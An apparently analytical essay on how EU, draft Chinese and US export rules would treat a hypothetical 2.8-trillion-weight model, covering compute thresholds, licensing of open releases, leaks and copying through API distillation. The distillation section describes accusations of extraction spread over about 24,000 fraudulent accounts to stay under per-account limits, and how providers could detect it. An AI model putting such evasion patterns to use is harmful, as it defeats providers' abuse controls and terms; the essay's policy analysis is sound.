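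### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese company plans to release a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It is a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion of them for each token, and the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens. The training compute is:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The calculation counts only the weights active for a given token, because the others aren't used to process it. Training would take about 8.4 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, and would cost about $25 million at $3 per chip-hour.

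| Rule | Test | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Met: presumed systemic risk |
| China's draft | At least 10²⁶ operations | Not met: 12 per cent of the limit |
| China's draft | At least 2 trillion weights | Met: restricted, with an automatic licence for open release |
| China's draft | World's top ten | Depends on the evaluations and the date |
| US rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Closed weights and more than 10²⁶ operations | Not met on either count |
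| Current US law | Published technology | No licence once the weights are public |

Which limits apply depends heavily on design choices that have little to do with danger. If the model used 40 billion weights per token instead of 50 billion, its training compute would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's limit. If it still used 50 billion per token but had 1.9 trillion weights in total instead of 2.8 trillion, its training compute would stay the same, but the Chinese size limit would no longer apply. A dense model, which would use all 2.8 trillion weights for every token, would need 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations, 56 times as many as with 50 billion, and would exceed every numerical limit in the table.

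Compute is probably the better rough guide to ability, since it rises with both the size of the active network and the amount of training. But it can leave out the effects of later training, such as the training that made Kimi K3.1 Pro much better at hacking than K3. A number that a developer can calculate from its training plan is useful for deciding which models to test, but it can't replace testing them.

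The ranking test in China's draft comes closer to measuring ability, but public rankings mostly measure usefulness, so a model could be excellent at biology or hacking and still place twentieth overall. None of the three governments has set a numerical limit on the abilities that worry them most, such as a model's success rate in attacking simulated networks. Britain's AI Security Institute already measures such abilities, although the results depend on the tools and number of attempts that testers allow.

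The three sets of rules would also apply at different times. The company would register or apply for its licence before uploading the file. In Europe it would have to notify the Commission soon after it knew the training run would exceed the limit, which could be months before the upload. The United States would require nothing from it unless it trained the model on rented American chips that came under the remote-access rule.

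### A licence for the first copy only

China's draft requires a licence for an open release but excludes technology that is already public, so the licence controls only the initial release. Once the weights are online, anyone, including foreign companies and criminals, can share them without the Chinese government's approval.

For most technologies, it would be sensible to exempt what has already been published, since everyone already has it. For weights, this means that the authorities have to catch every mistake before the upload. An automatic licence could also do much good only at the first release, yet "file and export at once" leaves no time to examine the model. A waiting period of a few weeks, with test results attached to the application, would give officials that time. It would also slow companies that have recently published their weights within two weeks of announcing a model,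 and it would let officials delay releases for other reasons.

Illegal releases are harder to handle because punishing an employee who leaks a restricted model does not make the weights private again. The published summaries exclude technology that entered the public domain "through open source, published academic papers or other means". Read literally, "other means" could include a leak, so people who later share the file would be doing nothing wrong. A government might well reject that reading, but enforcing a different one against foreigners would be nearly impossible.

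New versions raise the same question in a milder form. Suppose a Chinese company trains the public weights of a 2.8-trillion-weight model a little further and releases the result. The original is exempt, but the improved weights are new and over the size limit, so the company presumably needs another licence. A company in Singapore could publish the same improvement freely, at least under Chinese law. The rule would then give Chinese developers more paperwork than foreigners who build on their work. This difference is trivial if licences are automatic, but it would matter a great deal if the ministry started refusing applications.

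This is fairly reassuring for a country that depends on Chinese models. Under the draft, any version it has already downloaded would stay legal to use and share, though it could lose access to the next version.

### Copying through the API

The draft treats API access as harmless to China's control of its technology because the weights stay in China, but a rival can still train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The rival gets examples of good work, without the original model's weights or the probabilities it gave to other possible words. These examples can be very valuable in tasks such as programming, where a complete solution is much harder to produce than to imitate.

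American companies made this a public dispute in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract answers from its models and disguising where the requests came from. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its family of models. It attributed some 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude's answers to train competing models.

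If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. Those tokens would be 0.08 per cent of the 40 trillion in the example above, so nobody could build a leading model from copied answers alone. Copied answers could still make a large difference at the end of training, when developers use relatively little data to turn a raw model into a good assistant or programmer.

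This is hard to stop because the activity is spread over so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would miss it, so a provider has to notice suspiciously similar questions coming from thousands of accounts.

The Chinese companies' gains are disputed, and outsiders can't check them because only the providers have the logs. The accusations come from competitors that want stricter export controls. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges can hardly explain its general success, though MiniMax's 13 million are harder to dismiss as a factor. The accusers' position is also awkward because American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Using a model's answers against the provider's terms may be a breach of contract,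 but whether it infringes copyright is much less clear, since American copyright protects only works with a human author.

The same weakness would affect China's restricted models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing the weights. Under the draft, either company could offer a restricted model by API to customers in the United States, who could train their own models on its answers without the Chinese government reviewing any transfer. The exclusion for lightweight versions would weaken the restrictions further, because a small model trained to imitate a restricted one could leave China as a file on a user's phone.

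AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that this arrangement is attractive because it lets Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government monitors transfers of the underlying technology. The arrangement is reasonable if Beijing mainly wants to keep the weights of its best closed models out of foreign hands, but it does little to keep those models' abilities from spreading abroad.

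The US order of June 2026 took the opposite approach and blocked access to the service. This stops copying through the API by people who obey the order or can't disguise themselves, but it also stops every legitimate foreign customer. Identity checks would be less drastic. A provider could ask for proof of who owns a company before allowing heavy use, much as operators of shared data centres now must. A researcher in Nairobi would then have to prove her affiliations again to use a closed model, but could download Kimi K3 without giving her name.
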